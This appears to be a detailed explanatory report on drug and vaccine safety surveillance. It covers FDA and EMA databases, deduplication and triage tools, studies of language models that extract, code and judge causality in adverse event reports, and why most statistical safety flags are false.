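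The critics also object that FDA opened no formal comment period before the launch. They cite a 2016 US law that requires expert input, but that requirement covers FDA's guidelines on best practice in drug safety surveillance, not the design of a website. Their practical requests are more persuasive than this legal argument. They want FDA to display the limitations when a user runs a search, to train clinicians and the public, and to document and validate any AI used for signal detection. FDA could do all of this without withholding any reports. Adding the missing denominator would be much harder, because American data on drug use is scattered among insurers, pharmacy benefit managers and health systems.

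CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* notes that it is unclear how FDA will assess whether reports are credible. VAERS also published unverified claims, but AEMS publishes reports in real time, which leaves less time to notice an error before the public sees it.

In the next phase, FDA plans a simpler reporting form, which could make the counts still harder to interpret. FDA sources told Fox News that 80% of reports never reach the agency because filing is so complicated. If a simpler form raised the share that arrives from 20% to 40%, the counts would double even if drugs caused no more harm, an effect called stimulated reporting. Disproportionality scores compare shares of reports, so they would change little if reports about every product and event doubled together. But a member of the public looking at the dashboard would see only the rising total.

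### Duplicates and triage

FDA's analysts may be working with cleaner data than the public has. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), FDA's parent department, publishes an annual inventory of its AI uses. A 2024 entry, *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, describes a program that FDA applies to every existing and incoming report in FAERS. The program uses a language-processing tool to extract clinical details from the free text, then combines these with the coded fields to estimate whether two reports describe the same case. HHS listed the program under "Implementation and Assessment", as support for FDA's own data mining, and stated that the program provides no information to the public.

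Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses vigiMatch to find duplicate reports in VigiBase. The database held 42 million reports when Norén gave his interview. That makes about 880 trillion possible pairs, too many for any team of people to compare.

Wrongly removing a separate report is worse than missing a duplicate. A missed duplicate wastes some of an assessor's time on a case series that is smaller than it looks, but removing a separate report could lead the centre to detect a signal late or not at all. Norén says that guarding against this by having a person review every possible duplicate has also gone wrong. A simple set of rules caught nearly all the true duplicates along with masses of false ones, and the reviewers became so desensitised that they missed the real ones.

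FDA has the Information Visualization Platform (InfoViP) for triaging adverse event reports. As HHS's *Information Visualization Platform (InfoViP) to Support Analysis of adverse event reports* explains, it extracts data from the written accounts, combines the data with the coded fields and helps reviewers decide which reports to read first. It can also display a series of cases visually, but the reviewers still make the assessment.

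An FDA official said in February 2024 that his office had launched InfoViP in 2022 (Eglovitch, 2024), yet the HHS (2024) inventory listed it as still in acquisition or development. FDA may have been using one version while it built the next. Either way, the stage listed in the inventory is not a reliable guide to whether staff are using a tool.

A smaller FDA tool, which HHS lists as in operation, looks for product quality problems. According to HHS's *MedWatch Dashboard*, the tool flags products based on changes in reporting over time and summarises the comments by topic. Review staff then verify its findings.

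### Signal detection in Europe and at the WHO centre

Uppsala's vigiRank combines disproportionality with other features of the case series, including the reports' geographic spread, quality and content. Eight detailed reports from five countries might therefore rank above twenty nearly empty ones from a single country. The ranking determines what assessors read first, which matters when they cannot read everything, but a high rank does not by itself establish a signal.

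The centre has two related tools: vigiGrade, which scores how complete a report is, and vigiGroup, which clusters reports that may describe the same illness under different codes. Clustering could help with a drug like pelorine, the fictional migraine tablet. If one doctor records a kidney stone, another pain in the side and a third blood in the urine, each pairing of drug and code may have too few reports to be flagged. Norén also describes research on software that suggests which terms an assessor should include in a search.

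EMA's use of AI is less certain. In August, Wood (2026) wrote in *How AI Can Assist With Postmarketing Changes* that EMA had rolled out AI-enabled signal detection for authorised medicines in the second quarter. Wood is chief product officer at a company that sells drug safety software. The EMA workplan she cites dates from February, so it can show only that EMA planned the release. Without confirmation from EMA, it is safer to treat the system as announced rather than in use. According to Wood, the plan also includes AI screening of serious unexpected reactions to experimental drugs, scheduled for 2027.

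FDA may already use machine learning to detect safety signals. HHS listed a tool called "Pharmacovigilance machine learning to detect excess safety signal" as in operation in 2024, but the list gives only its name and stage. A project to evaluate signal detection in electronic health records was still in development.

### The vaccine tool at the US health department

HHS has not deployed the most disputed project. Its 2024 inventory entry for the project, *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, gives a start date of December 2023 and describes a modest tool that FDA was building in-house. A large language model would give reviewers customised answers to their questions about the vaccine reports.

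The 2025 inventory describes a more ambitious purpose for the tool, according to Mother Jones' *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool*, which Wired first published. The tool is meant to find patterns across the reports and generate hypotheses about the negative effects of vaccines, so the software, rather than a person, would suggest which possible harms to investigate. HHS had rated the earlier version as affecting neither safety nor people's rights, a rating that is harder to defend for the new purpose.

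The 2025 inventory, the latest that HHS lists, recorded the tool as not yet deployed. No reliable report of a deployment has appeared since.

There is a reasonable case for building a language model tool to search VAERS. Jesse Goodman, an infectious disease physician at Georgetown University, told Wired that language models could detect unknown vaccine problems. VAERS has helped find real problems, including a rare clotting disorder after the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine and heart inflammation, mainly in younger males, after the mRNA vaccines. Government scientists have also searched VAERS with older language-processing software for years, so Leslie Lenert, a former director of public health informatics at CDC, was not surprised that HHS would try a newer kind.

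Goodman nevertheless expects many false alerts, each of which would need follow-up by people who understand vaccines, statistics and the weaknesses of language models, and CDC has lost many of its staff. Lenert adds that these models can invent convincing falsehoods. The reports that suggested a hypothesis cannot also confirm it, and Lenert says analysts need to pair VAERS with other sources of data.

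Other worries concern the officials who would receive the output. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has long criticised vaccines and claims that VAERS suppresses the true rate of side effects. Vinay Prasad, then head of FDA's biologics centre, reportedly blamed the COVID-19 vaccine for the deaths of at least ten children in a memo that cited no evidence. The deaths came from VAERS reports that FDA staff had already reviewed, and more than a dozen former FDA commissioners publicly objected to the stricter vaccine rules he proposed. A more accurate model would not solve this problem, since Prasad did not need a language model to draw a conclusion from unverified reports. But a tool that produces many fluent hypotheses could give officials more of them to choose from.

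### Drafting assessments

There is much less public evidence that regulators use AI to write safety assessments. Citeline's *AI and Adverse Events* reports that, according to FDA officials, judging whether a drug caused an event still requires human expertise. FDA officials have also said that AI cannot yet fully replace experts in work on case reports.

The closest disclosed example is CDC's current pilot of OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches for sources and writes a report on them. CDC's pilot covers general research questions, not the assessment of suspected side effects. In an internal study reported by FedScoop, the agency itself judged that 94% of prompts produced "successful, high-quality reports", most within 30 minutes.

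The FDA and EMA now compare their experience in a standing group on AI in pharmacovigilance. The group meets every two or three months, with Japan and Canada as observers. Wood writes that it discusses uses of AI ranging from extracting adverse events to evaluating signals.

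## How reliably do AI models read reports and judge cause?

AI models do fairly well at tasks whose answers a person can check, such as matching "stomach ache" to a standard code. They do worse at judging whether a drug caused an event. Experts often disagree about causation, which makes the accuracy of a model's judgments hard to measure.

Much of the evidence comes from small studies that nobody has repeated elsewhere. In *Application of Language Models for the Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, Schreier, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) found 49 papers published between January 2015 and October 2025, 33 of them on detecting adverse events after a drug was approved. They name limited testing on outside data as one of the main obstacles to wider use.

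### Extracting facts from reports

In a pilot study, Wu and colleagues at FDA compared how well two models find safety-relevant concepts in the free text of reports. They took BioBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical papers, and trained it further on hand-labelled reports. They gave Llama-4, a large general model from Meta, only written instructions. They used 80% of about 800 labelled drug reports to train BioBERT and the other 20% to test both models. They did much the same with an older set of labelled vaccine reports.

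BioBERT achieved an F1 score of 0.54 on the drug reports and 0.53 on the vaccine reports, against 0.42 and 0.31 for Llama-4. F1 combines precision, which is another name for positive predictive value, with recall, another name for sensitivity. It runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × correct items / (items the model marked + items the people marked)

Suppose people marked ten phrases in a report and a model marked eight, five of which match exactly. The F1 score is 2 × 5/(8 + 10) = 0.56. If two of the model's other three phrases were right except that they began a word too early, such as "severe flank pain" instead of "flank pain", lenient scoring would accept them and the F1 would rise to 0.78. The FDA pilot used strict scoring, so a score near 0.5 does not mean that the model misread half of the text.

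Strict marking lowered Llama-4's scores in particular. Its errors included made-up start and end positions for phrases, misplaced boundaries and confused labels. These errors matter to a regulator, who needs to trace each extracted fact back to the words that support it, but they come partly from the model miscounting characters rather than misreading the text.

The result does not rank today's strongest models, because stronger ones have appeared since Meta released Llama-4 in April 2025. BioBERT was also trained on some 640 examples of how these annotators drew their boundaries, while Llama-4 was given none. Wu and colleagues present the figures to illustrate that training on the task can help, and plan to publish the full details separately.

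Language models seem more accurate when the text is more regular. The 95.1% accuracy that Kefala and colleagues measured was for the side-effects section of product labels, which is mostly lists of reactions. A patient's story is less regular, and may mention a symptom that the patient did not have, that began years earlier, or that a relative had.

A model can also help a person read faster. *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026) tested this with reviewers who searched clinical notes for skin reactions caused by the immune system. With the model's help, the reviewers' F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.88, and the average review took about half as long. Agreement between reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.50 to 0.82.

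Kappa is agreement after an allowance for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two reviewers each answer "no" to 90% of cases at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Observed agreement of 82% therefore gives a kappa of 0, and 91% gives 0.5. The rise in the skin study is large, but reviewers who all see the same model output may agree partly because they share its mistakes. The higher F1 suggests that shared mistakes were not the main reason for the rise.

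### Coding the events

After extraction, a person or a program has to turn the reporter's words into a code from the MedDRA dictionary. Wu and colleagues cite a system called ALIGN, in which language models propose codes and then evaluate their own choices. Its accuracy was 87–90%.

de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, tested 33 models on a similar task. They took 437 clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese, used a search engine to retrieve likely matches from 73,563 labelled concepts, and asked each model to pick the best code. Of the 33 models, 28 scored an F1 above 0.8 and ten scored above 0.85. Improving the search engine could add up to four points, since a model cannot pick a code that the search has failed to find. The codes came from a classification for primary care that is far smaller than MedDRA, so the scores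 may not carry over.

Small differences in how a term is written also split the same event across separate entries. *CTG-DB* (2026), a project to standardise the safety data in a US trial registry, had to merge entries such as "Nausea G1", where "G1" is a severity grade, with plain "Nausea". When its software tried to match the registry's terms for patients' conditions to MedDRA, it found an exact match for 10.5% of the distinct terms, an approximate match for another 43.8%, and no match for almost half.

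The effect of coding errors on a disproportionality score depends on which reports contain them. In the earlier hypothetical database, 20 of the drug's 1,000 reports mentioned the event, which gave a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 2.00 and a lower bound of 1.30 for the reporting odds ratio (ROR).

- If the software gives the wrong code to 10% of the event's reports for every drug alike, the 20 reports become 18 and the 9,980 that concern other drugs become 8,982. The PRR is still 2.00, and the lower bound slips to 1.27.
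- If it miscodes eight of this drug's 20 reports and none of the others, the PRR falls to 1.20 and the lower bound to 0.68. The flag disappears.

Software with an average accuracy of 90% may therefore do little harm, or it may miss a signal. A miss could easily happen with a new drug if doctors describe its unusual reaction in words the software has rarely processed. Errors can also create false signals. If the software records a migraine patient's migraine as a side effect, a migraine drug will appear to cause migraines.

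A MedDRA term can belong to more than one organ class, and MedDRA designates one of them as primary. Kefala and colleagues' software doesn't look up the primary class but assigns one according to the order of its files. An analysis by organ could therefore count some reactions under a class other than their primary one.

### Finding duplicates

Duplicate reports can push a harmless drug-event pair over a threshold. Suppose three patients have had an event, and EudraVigilance receives one patient's case separately from a doctor, a manufacturer and a company that read about it in a journal. The database now holds five reports, which is EMA's usual minimum for a flag. A false match, which treats two patients' reports as duplicates, removes a real patient from the count and can keep a harmful pair below the threshold.

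Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues at Uppsala Monitoring Centre measured both kinds of error in *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*. They used a January 2023 copy of VigiBase, without the COVID-19 vaccine reports, to compare a new version of vigiMatch with the one the centre has used for over a decade. True duplicates are so rare among random pairs that the new version had to compare 20.5 billion pairs of medicine reports before it flagged 100. A doctor read those 100 pairs.

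Of the pairs that the new version flagged, 54% were true duplicates for medicines and 92% for vaccines. The old version, which the centre uses only for medicines, managed 41%. With 100 pairs for each version, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so 54% against 41% is suggestive but not conclusive. Recall also improved. On lists of known duplicates, most of them from national regulators, the new version found 40–86% of the medicine pairs, depending on the list, against 24–53% for the old one. (Even a person could not find them all, because national agencies hold details that the anonymised reports in VigiBase leave out.)

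One African country had 19,042 reports in VigiBase. Removing the duplicates suspected by the old version would have left 13,363, a loss of 30%. The doctor checked 15 of the flagged pairs, and none was a true duplicate. With the new version, 18,756 reports would remain, and six of the 15 pairs checked were true duplicates. The old version treats a match on a globally rare drug as strong evidence that two reports describe the same patient. But if a country gives that drug to thousands of people in a public health campaign, many of its reports will match by coincidence. The new version uses each country's own reporting rates instead of global ones.

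A global average can therefore hide a failure that falls almost entirely on a few countries. Even with the new version, deleting one report from every flagged pair of medicine reports would remove a separate patient's report nearly half the time. The doctor judged many of these false matches to be related in some other way, so a person may still learn something by reading both reports.

### What a summary can leave out

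Language models write fluent summaries. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which the models performed strongly on long clinical texts, but also warn that a coherent summary may omit a clinically important detail or overstate the evidence of causation.

In a report about pelorine, the fictional migraine tablet, a man of 52 has a kidney stone seven weeks after his first tablet. He stops taking the drug, the stone passes and he recovers. The last line of the doctor's account mentions a scan that had already shown the stone a month before the first tablet, so pelorine cannot have caused it. A summary that left out only the scan would read well and be accurate in each sentence, but it would wrongly suggest that pelorine caused the stone.

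Common automatic scores such as ROUGE and BLEU would barely reflect the loss. They measure how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, so leaving out one clause lowers the score only slightly, however important the clause is. A reviewer who reads only the summary can't notice that something is missing either. A better test would be to list beforehand the facts that could decide each case, such as dates, earlier illnesses and other drugs, and count how many the summary keeps. The test would also include checking for small changes in meaning, as when "a rash after the injection" becomes "a rash due to the injection".

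### How people judge cause

Causality assessment is a judgement of how likely it is that the product caused the event. Ohta, Ota and Ohta (2026), in *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, distinguish between judging a single case and judging the evidence from a whole population. For a single case, assessors mainly consider:

- **Timing.** The event must follow the drug, after a delay that makes biological sense.
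- **Recovery on stopping**, which specialists call dechallenge. This counts for less if the event would have passed anyway or the patient also received treatment for it.
- **Recurrence on restarting**, or rechallenge. It is strong evidence but rare, because doctors seldom repeat a drug that seems to have harmed someone.
- **Other causes**, such as the illness itself, another drug or an infection.

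The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, turns these considerations into ten questions. An unknown answer scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event appear after the patient received the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or receiving an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event return when the patient restarted the drug? | +2 | −1 |
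| Could other causes alone explain the event? | −1 | +2 |
| Did the event return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| Did a test find the drug at a toxic concentration? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted in a similar way to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful".

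Algarvio and colleagues describe a real case in which one answer can change the rating. A 50-year-old man developed hives on the day he took the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. He stopped the drug, received a steroid and recovered within a day. He had also taken paracetamol, and the report did not explain why he needed the antibiotic. Hives are a known reaction (+1), they followed the drug (+2) and they went away when he stopped it (+1). If a clinician saw the rash, that adds 1, for a total of 5. An assessor who sees no other plausible cause adds 2, which makes the case "probable" at 7, while one who thinks the infection or the paracetamol could explain the hives subtracts 1, which makes it "possible" at 4.

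The other common scheme, from WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), uses categories instead of points. Assessors rate the link between drug and event as "certain", "probable/likely", "possible" or "unlikely". Two further categories cover cases that need more data and cases that cannot be assessed. "Possible" typically means that the timing is reasonable but another drug or disease could also explain the event.

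Some software already imitates this kind of judgement. Since 2018, the regional drug safety centre in Porto has used a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) when its experts are short of time. For the ciprofloxacin case, the network gave an 83% probability that the centre's expert would choose "probable", which is different from the probability that ciprofloxacin caused the hives.

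Algarvio and colleagues report positive predictive values of 71.4% for the network's "definitive" ratings and 87.3% for its "probable" ratings. They also write that its errors were always conservative, one level below the expert's rating. These claims cannot both be true, because no level is higher than "definitive". Whenever the network wrongly gave that rating, the expert must have given a lower one. The figures would make sense as sensitivities, such as the share of the expert's "definitive" cases that the network also rated "definitive". The centre has not updated the network since 2018, so it does not reflect the large number of vaccine reports that arrived in 2021.

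### How closely models match the experts

Early results with general language models were poor. In a 2025 study by Abate and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly followed WHO's method for vaccine cases in 34% of 150 reports about COVID-19 vaccines. Small models trained on biomedical text did better on a different task, assessing 150 FDA reports with the Naranjo scale. The best one matched the experts' final category in 63.3% of cases. In *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, TinyLlama, with only 1.1 billion parameters, reached 56.7% and did worst on the question about other causes.

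Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, then tested GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model, on 723 FDA reports. Three master's students and a doctor who assesses cases for a drug company supplied the reference answers, settling disagreements by discussion. GPT-5.2 matched these answers in 74.1% of cases on other causes, 65.4% on objective evidence and 63.6% on timing, but the kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.18, 0.22 and 0.01. Agreement was perfect on toxic concentrations, dose and previous reactions because the reports contained no such information, so every answer was 0.

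The experts scored timing as 0 in 99% of cases because the dates were missing. GPT-5.2 often gave 2 points anyway because it inferred from context that the event had followed the drug. This helps to explain why its final category matched the experts' in only 45% of a sample of 100 cases. Across the 723 cases, the total scores from GPT-5.2 and the experts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

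Across all cases, changing the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, made no difference. But when an optimisation program searched for a temperature for each of the 100 cases, agreement with the experts rose from 45% to 72%. This gain is weak evidence of how the model would do on new reports, because the program judged each output by its match with the experts' answers, which nobody has for a new report. Repeated attempts can also raise a score by luck. A model with a 45% chance of matching would match at least once in two independent attempts 70% of the time. With a different formula for judging the outputs, the search reached only 61–64%.

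The published percentages imply that the experts called 65 of the 100 cases "possible" and 35 "doubtful". Calling every case "possible" would have matched the experts 65% of the time, far more often than the untuned model did.

*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes a system that divided causality assessment among four AI agents. One searched the medical literature, one checked the product label, one classified the event as an observable sign or a subjective symptom, and one reasoned about the case. For the hardest questions, the system could also retrieve similar cases that experts had assessed. The test covered 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 FDA reports.

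The final categories agreed in 79.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.587. Agreement on other causes was 85.4%, but the kappa was only 0.269. Several features of the study make these figures hard to interpret:

- The agents did not assign the scores. A junior assessor read their output and did so, and a junior assessor had also drafted the reference answers, which a senior expert then reviewed.
- One report supplied 371 of the pairs, almost a quarter of the total.
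- The retrieved examples came from the same set of cases as the test, although the system excluded the report under assessment.
- For objective evidence, where kappa was 0.922, the agent only classified the type of event. A rash counts as observable whether or not anyone examined this patient's rash.
- The software cut the text of each case to 1,400 characters, so a decisive detail near the end of a long case would have been lost.

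Retrieval seemed to raise agreement with the experts on other causes from 65.0% to 83.3%, but only in 60 pairs that the researchers picked because the first answers had disagreed with the experts on at least one question. A second attempt at such cases tends to look better even if retrieval adds nothing.

The cleanest of these comparisons is *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Three experts independently assessed 337 drugs in 55 FDA cases with the WHO-UMC scheme, and their majority view became the reference. The researchers tested two versions of GPT-5.4 and two of Gemini 2.5, with six styles of instruction and five runs each. Kappa ranged from 0.368 to 0.641 and accuracy from 58.3% to 80.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lighter of the two Gemini models, produced the best results.

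Its F1 score was 0.898 for "unlikely" and 0.794 for "probable", but only 0.293 for "possible". The score of 0.793 for "certain" is based on five examples. The cases were also easier than usual, because the researchers chose reports with full start and end dates for every drug and presented the data in a tidy, standard format.

| Study | System | Cases compared | Agreement with experts | Agreement if the answer were always the commonest category |
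|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heckmann and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 100 reports | 45%, or 72% after tuning | 65% |
| Lopez and colleagues | Four agents, with a person scoring | 1,562 pairs | 79% | 56% |
| Ha and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, best setting | 337 drugs | 80% | 61% |

The three percentages are not comparable because the schemes, reports and experts differ. The last column gives a better idea of how much each system added.

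### Overconfidence and human disagreement

In another FDA pilot, Wu and colleagues gave a language model a single, well-documented series of cases and asked it whether each had enough information to assess cause. The model agreed well with human reviewers on the clear cases, but it tended to accept ambiguous cases that the reviewers had rejected as impossible to assess. The finding is preliminary, and the researchers give no error rate.

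GPT-5.2 showed a similar tendency in Heckmann and colleagues' study. Before tuning, it rated 31 of the 100 cases "probable", while the experts rated none of them that way. The agents in Lopez and colleagues' study instead more often attributed events to something other than the drug, so language models are not always overconfident. But where overconfidence occurs, it affects the cases that most need human review. If a company or regulator lets the software settle the cases it treats as clear, an overconfident model will settle too many without that review.

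A model can answer consistently and still judge cause poorly. In Ha and colleagues' study, the best setting gave nearly the same answers on all five runs (kappa 0.915) but did badly on "possible" cases.

Human reviewers are an unreliable standard too. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers fully agreed on a two-way classification of cause in only about 61% of cases. In the rest, the "correct" answer depends on who sat on the panel or who won the argument. A model that matched every unanimous case and guessed at random in the others would score about 80%. A model that scored 90% might have better judgement, or it might have learnt the habits of one panel. Researchers could find out which by having a second panel assess the same cases and checking whether the model agrees with the first panel more often than the second panel does.

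Agreement can be far lower, as in a 2007 study cited by Heckmann and colleagues, where five senior experts assessed 31 drug and event pairs and agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.05). But training helps. The experts in Ha and colleagues' study missed their own agreement target in a first trial round, discussed how to interpret the criteria, and reached 0.762 in the main study.

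### Do irrelevant details change the answer?

Reports often mention a patient's job, family or living conditions. Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025), in *Robust or Suggestible?*, tested whether such details affect a model's judgement. Using 1,000 FDA reports about adults with cancer, they gave GPT-4o and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small medical model, each patient's age, sex, weight, disease and drug, and asked whether a particular adverse event would happen. They then added one of 25 descriptions, such as "a homeowner" or "a widowed person", and told the model to answer as a general practitioner, a specialist or a patient.

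Every event had really been reported, so "yes" always counted as correct. The differences were large:

| Model and role | Description | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as general practitioner | Person experiencing homelessness | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o as general practitioner | Homeowner | 51.8% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama as patient | Less than high school education | 73.8% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama as patient | Postgraduate degree | 43.4% |
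| Bio-Medical-Llama as general practitioner | Arabic speaker | 60.6% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama as general practitioner | English speaker | 40.8% |

The margin of error on each figure is about three points, so chance cannot explain these gaps. Some of the models' explanations were absurd, including one that attributed hair loss during chemotherapy partly to the patient being a high-school graduate.

But the instructions came close to asking for this behaviour. They stated that the answer without the description was "yes", then told the model to incorporate the description and think again. The experiment shows that these models will invent a medical role for a social detail when told to use it, but not that they would do so while reading an ordinary report. The event had happened in every case, so a model that always answered "yes" would also have scored 100%. Housing or insurance can also sometimes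 matter medically, for example by affecting whether a patient takes the drug as prescribed.

A more realistic test would give a current model the same report with and without the detail, under neutral instructions. It would also include events that the drug did not cause. This test would take little effort, and a safety agency would learn much more from it.

### Will better models close the gap?

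Optimists argue that models are improving fast and that these studies already lag behind them. GPT-5.2 beat the best of the small biomedical models on every Naranjo question without special training for the task. On the question about other causes, agreement rose from 52.7% to 74.1%. Retrieval could supply facts that a model lacks, such as the known side effects of a new drug, and separate agents could check one another's work. Heckmann and colleagues conclude that general models have largely closed the gap that specialised medical training was meant to close.

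The opposing argument is that the task itself is poorly specified, so even a stronger model would have no definite target. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody has written down the steps of expert causality assessment in a form a computer could follow, and that an assessment must also convince another expert. According to Ohta and colleagues, official guidance on AI rarely specifies what information such a system needs or how good the data must be.

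Much of the information needed to judge cause is also missing from the reports. Of the 1,484,350 FDA cases from 2024 that Ha and colleagues searched, only 6,228 (0.4%) recorded that the event had returned when the patient restarted the drug. Retrieval can find a product label, but not the date a patient took a tablet if nobody wrote it down. GPT-5.2 did better than the earlier model on the individual questions but worse on the final category (45% against 63.3%), partly because it filled such gaps with plausible guesses.

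AI models will probably get better at extraction, coding and duplicate detection, because people can verify most of the answers and the errors look like ones that training, better search and local data can reduce. Causality assessment is probably harder to improve. In Ha and colleagues' study, experts agreed much more closely once they had settled the rules, and a model could then follow those rules. But "possible" will remain a difficult category as long as it covers cases with evidence both for and against the drug as the cause.

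Better models could still improve the evidence. When a report is incomplete, a model could identify the missing fact that would most affect the judgement, such as a start date or an earlier scan, instead of choosing a category. Someone could then ask the doctor for it while the records are still easy to find. None of these studies tested this approach.

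## Why are most statistical flags false, and how are they sorted?

Most statistical flags are false because real harms are rare among the drug and event pairs screened. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 pairs, of which 200 are real harms, using a method with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The method flags 160 of the real harms and 1,996 (2%) of the 99,800 harmless pairs. Of the 2,156 flags, 160 are real harms, so the positive predictive value is about 7%.

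The agency then adds an AI filter that removes 90% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones.

| | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value | Real harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 160 | 1,996 | 7% | 40 |
| Algorithm and filter | 144 | 200 | 42% | 56 |

These figures are illustrative, and whether such a filter is worth having depends on how many flags people can read. If reviewers have time for all 2,156, the filter saves them a great deal of work but loses 16 real harms. If they have time for only 500 and pick them at random, they will come across about 37 real harms without the filter and all 144 of the remaining ones with it. (Real agencies rank flags before reading them, so they would gain less than this.)

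The number of real harms a filter discards is also harder to measure than the gain in positive predictive value. An agency learns its positive predictive value by following up the flags it keeps, but to estimate how many harms it missed, someone has to investigate a sample of the discarded flags as well.

### Where false flags come from

Some harmless drug-event pairs are much more likely than others to raise a flag. One common reason is confounding by indication, in which the illness that a drug treats causes the event. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026) discusses the example of esketamine, a nasal spray for treatment-resistant depression. An earlier study by Gastaldon and colleagues analysed 962 esketamine cases that FDA received in the drug's first year on the market. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) was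 24 for suicidal thoughts and 5.75 for completed suicide. But people with this kind of depression have a high risk of suicidal thoughts before their first dose.

Gastaldon and colleagues therefore also compared esketamine with venlafaxine, an older antidepressant. The flags for suicide attempts and completed suicide disappeared, but the flag for suicidal and self-injurious thoughts remained. Even that flag may reflect the illness rather than the drug, since many people on venlafaxine have depression that is easier to treat.

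Analysts can also restrict the comparison to reports about patients with the same illness. *Co-Occurrence Patterns of Symptom and Functional Burden Associated with Tofacitinib and Upadacitinib* does this for two arthritis drugs, using only reports that list rheumatoid arthritis as the reason for treatment. According to the paper, this prevents symptoms of the disease from raising a flag by themselves, but that is true only if patients on the different drugs are equally ill. If doctors reserve one drug for severe cases, reports about it will still mention painful joints more often.

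Stimulated reporting affects esketamine too. FDA allows its use only in certified healthcare settings, partly because it can cause sedation and dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings. The safety programme that imposes this restriction also includes requests for reports of both effects. The ROR was 238 for sedation and 1,613 for dissociation. Both effects are real, so these flags are not false, but the requests inflate the scores.

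Publicity can inflate the score for a particular pair in the same way. Omachonu and colleagues cite evidence that reports to the FDA about most drugs approved between 2006 and 2010 rose for three quarters and then stayed roughly level. This pattern differs from the Weber effect, a peak about two years after launch that specialists once expected for any new drug, so analysts can't rely on one standard curve to correct for a drug's newness.

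Reporting could also change under an October 2026 proposal by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, to pay doctors for reporting suspected vaccine injuries to VAERS. The proposal is part of a wider HHS effort to study and document health problems reported after vaccination, according to The Straits Times' *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. HHS will also require electronic health records to capture these events.

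Paying health professionals for reports would address lack of time, one of the main reasons they don't report. It would also give doctors a reason to report events they would otherwise have dismissed as coincidence. If reporting rose more for some vaccines or events than for others, new flags could appear without any new harm, so analysts would need to examine reports from before and after the change separately.

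Duplicates are another source of false flags. In 2025, EMA assessed 202,820 suspected duplicate pairs in EudraVigilance and created 106,666 merged reports, about twice as many as in 2024. It attributes part of the increase to a more precise algorithm and part to clearing clusters of duplicates from Canadian data. Duplicates can also lower the score of a drug-event pair, because duplicate reports of the same event with other drugs raise the expected count.

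CIOMS describes a deduplication program at an unnamed regulator whose reviewers use FDA's InfoViP. By 30 July 2025, the program had screened more than 30 million past reports and was handling about 8,000 new ones a day, too many for people to check. The regulator had no solid plan for quality assurance, and nobody had yet investigated how removing the suspected duplicates affects signal detection.

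Coding choices create flags for things that are not side effects. *Oritavancin safety*, a study of an antibiotic, excluded codes such as "off label use" and "multiple use of single-use product", which describe how people used the drug. It also excluded "incorrect drug administration rate", which makes sense in a search for side effects, but an agency looking for medication errors would want to keep that code. Detailed codes can also turn one experience into several flags. A patient who feels drowsy, detached and unsteady after esketamine might contribute to separate flags for sedation, dissociation and feeling drunk.

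Finally, a method that makes enough comparisons will raise some flags by chance. With a 95% interval, about 2.5% of harmless pairs, or 2,500 in 100,000, would have a lower bound above the threshold even if the data were perfect. Under EMA's rule, a pair needs to cross the threshold in only one of five regions, so it has up to five chances to be flagged. A harmless pair with plenty of reports in every region has a 1 − 0.975^5, or about 12%, probability of crossing at least once by chance. The scrambled reports in Candore and colleagues' test raised extra flags in a similar way.

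### How reviewers sort the flags

Agencies usually begin with simple rules. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes two that reduce the number of flags: setting a minimum value for a statistical test, or ranking the pairs by estimated risk and keeping a fixed number from the top. A fixed number suits a team with limited hours, but a pair's chance of review then depends on how many stronger-looking pairs are on the same list.

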